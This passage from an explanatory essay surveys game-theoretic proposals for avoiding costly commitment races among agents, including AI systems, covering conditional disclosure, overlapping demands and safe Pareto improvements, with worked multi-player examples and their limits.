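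A fourth rule lets agents improve on a hasty result. In the designer's example, two drivers play chicken. A crash is worth −100 to each, driving on while the other swerves is worth 10, and swerving is worth −20. The second driver offers to stop, admit publicly that the first is tougher, and pay her 1 if she stops too. She would get 11 and he would get −1. The rule lets her make her decision depend on his later commitment, so she can accept without trusting him.

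With three parties, this rule can bring back the original problem. Letting earlier commitments depend on later ones could create circular dependencies. To prevent them, the designer suggests that an agent who makes such an offer must not let its own decision depend on any commitment published in between. If C makes an offer to A, C's commitment can't depend on what B does, so B and C may collide. The designer isn't sure that this restriction would prevent every circular dependency in a larger group.

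Third parties can also undermine the secrecy that the procedure needs. An agent could announce its decision and pay a reliable middleman to submit it in scrambled form. If the middleman never reveals how he scrambled it, nobody can prove what he submitted, so nobody can cancel the commitment, but people who trust him will believe the announcement. The designer lists this as an unsolved problem. Agents might also commit outside the system. Agents who never interact have no shared system, so Boomerang can't stop an acausal race.

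### Disclosing secrets only to those who reciprocate

Agents may also end up in conflict because they don't know each other's strength or aims, and revealing such facts can be dangerous. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries disputing territory. The second country could avoid a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point, which is equally likely to be in either of two places. Suppose the first country would gain 2 by attacking the right place and lose 3 by attacking the wrong one. It won't attack without knowing which is right, because it would lose 0.5 on average. After an inspection, it would attack and gain 2, so the second country keeps the inspectors out.

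Di Giovanni and Clifton solve this by letting each player submit a device that reveals her private information only if the other players' devices meet certain conditions. The second country can then agree to admit inspectors only if the first has bound itself not to exploit what they find. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for any number of players. If players can verify what others disclose, they can reach in equilibrium any feasible payoffs that give each player at least as much as she could expect if the others pooled their information and punished her.

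If C submits the wrong device, A and B still disclose their secrets to each other, but not to C. The punishment may not work if C knows those secrets. This protects an agreement against one defector at a time. If B and C both submit other devices, the theorem doesn't guarantee that A can punish them effectively.

The model also excludes a race, because the players submit their devices simultaneously and the equilibrium assumes they already expect the same agreement. If A, B and C each submit a device for a different agreement, none of the devices match, and each treats the other two as defectors. Conditional disclosure can therefore remove one cause of conflict among agents who have settled on an agreement, but it doesn't help them choose one.

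### Limiting the damage when demands overlap

In April 2025 a forum user argued that agents don't need to hurry. An agent can think for as long as it likes if it commits before looking at what others have committed to. The user also recommended choosing a moderate demand and a limited punishment, so that a small overlap between agents' demands does limited harm.

In the user's example, two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. They start with 50% each, and the first part of the punishment reduces this to 49%. Each is now two points short, so each destroys another point of the other's share. This increases the shortfalls and leads to further, smaller reductions until both end up with 47%. The second part of the punishment is meant to discourage an agent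 from demanding 70% in the hope of meeting someone who asks for only 30%. Without it, that agent would get at least as much as a moderate one, whether or not it met such a person.

The damage grows quickly with the overlap. By the same calculation, two agents who each demand 55% end up with 35%, and two who each demand 60% end up with 20%.

With three agents, the same punishment destroys everything. Suppose each demands 34% and allows each of the others 33%. After the first reduction, each has 33%, one point short of its demand. The other two agents then each destroy half a point of its share, so it falls to 32%. It is now two points short and falls to 31%. The reductions never get smaller, so all three end up with nothing, even though their demands exceeded the total by only two points. If each destroyed only a quarter of a point for every point of shortfall, they would end up with 32% each.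 But to set the right rate, an agent has to know how many others there are, and in acausal bargaining it may not know.

The author soon found a more basic problem. The plan assumed that an agent could work out a sensible commitment without accidentally imagining the other side accurately enough for the other side to threaten it. On 13 April the author was no longer certain that the plan would work, and put the chance at 75%. Three days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw and gave up the claim that agents can easily resist acausal influence by not simulating others until they have committed. The author now claimed only that the plan could keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

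An agent needs some idea of what the others will demand, or its own demand may clash with theirs. But if it knows too much, it may have to adapt to them. With more agents, it has more demands to estimate and more chances to learn something that puts it at a disadvantage.

### Keeping the demands and changing the consequences

A safe Pareto improvement makes at least one agent better off and none worse off, however the agents would have bargained without it. CLR traces the idea to surrogate goals, which keep a threat in place but redirect it at something harmless. In another version, two sides bargain as before but agree that if they fail to reach a deal, they will accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting.

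*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies this to programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default way of bargaining. If the defaults would lead to a wasteful outcome, the programs look for an alternative that is at least as good for everyone, and adopt it if they all propose the same one. In the paper's example, two AI assistants must agree on one of three meeting times. The first is worth 3 to one user and 1 to the other, the second is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own user's favourite, no meeting happens and both users get nothing. If the assistants renegotiate, the users meet at the third time.

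DiGiovanni and colleagues show that a player never expects to lose by adding renegotiation to her program if she is certain that others won't punish her for it. They also address how to choose among several possible improvements. Each program can announce a set of outcomes it would accept, which may depend on the other programs, and the players then adopt an efficient outcome from the overlap. Under similar assumptions, every player is willing to include enough outcomes to guarantee each player at least her lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, which is 1 in the meeting example.

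The guarantee doesn't help in Slepnev's game. One player writing 10 and the others writing 0 is an efficient outcome, so the lowest efficient payoff is 0, the same as players get when their demands are incompatible. They can still renegotiate to something better, but the theorem doesn't ensure that they will.

DiGiovanni and colleagues say that having more than two players creates no new kind of problem, and their proofs cover any number. But if even one player doesn't renegotiate, everyone goes back to the default. If each of the others is 90% likely to take part, renegotiation is possible 90% of the time with two players, 81% with three and 39% with ten. Agreement is also harder to reach with more players. If each player insists on at least 4 out of 10, two players can both get that much, but three would need 12.

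A fallback can also make agents more aggressive. Suppose the three players will each get 3 after a collision if all of them renegotiate. Without the fallback, a player who expects a 70% chance of a collision would prefer a sure 3 to demanding 8, which is worth 2.4 on average. With it, demanding 8 is better if the chance that the others will both renegotiate is above 29%. If a collision follows and one of them doesn't renegotiate, the fallback has helped to cause a collision that it didn't resolve.

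*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) discusses two conditions that might prevent this. The first is that an agent makes the same demands whether or not the others take part. The second, which is stricter, is that it makes the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the others wouldn't take part. An agent that demands 60% from everyone meets the first condition but fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of a fallback. Researchers don't yet agree on whether the stricter condition is necessary.

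### Selling a bet on the collision

An outside party can sometimes help players who would otherwise end up in conflict. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies players who make a joint commitment before they play. They agree on what they will actually do, and what they will pay, for each result of a token game, a symbolic copy of the original game in which their choices have no direct effects. They then play the token game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that if it has the same strategic structure as the original, the players will make the same choices in it, but the agreed actions can make each result better than it would have been.

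Payments between the players can't achieve this in the number game. When one player gets 8 and the others get 1 each, there is nothing left to add to anyone's payoff, and changing only the other outcomes would alter the game's structure. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that bringing in an outsider makes an improvement possible in nearly every game where the players' total payoff can vary.

Suppose three players choose their numbers in the token game. If the total is above 10, they actually write numbers that add up to 10, collect the money, and give all of it to the outsider. Each ends up with nothing, as in the original game. The outsider pays in advance for the right to this money. If everyone expects a collision 80% of the time, as in the three-player equilibrium above, the right is worth about 8, or 2.67 for each player. The players also average 0.65 each from the game, so each gets about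 3.3 altogether, almost as much as from an equal split. The advance payment doesn't change their incentives, because they receive it whatever numbers they choose.

But the outsider now profits from collisions, as Carol profited from Bob's ruin, and will encourage them if she can. A player who secretly owned part of her claim would also lose less by making a high demand. The outsider might refuse to buy the claim if she thought the players could arrange to avoid collisions once they had her money. The players must all sign the contract before any of them has committed to a number, so it can't help players who have already started to race.

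The Center on Long-Term Risk is trying to find out when agents would choose safe Pareto improvements and what might prevent them. Its agenda gives the example of two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could promise to withdraw if their demands clashed, but might fear that the other would exploit this promise by demanding more. The existing results on renegotiation assume that agents commit independently. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument doesn't need this assumption, though this needs more careful checking. He also says that the algorithm behind the guaranteed minimum needs revision because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

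DiGiovanni warns that a hasty commitment could rule out safe Pareto improvements later, and that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. CLR plans to test whether current AI models recommend such hasty commitments. If a scheme needs all three agents to take part, one such commitment would be enough to block it.
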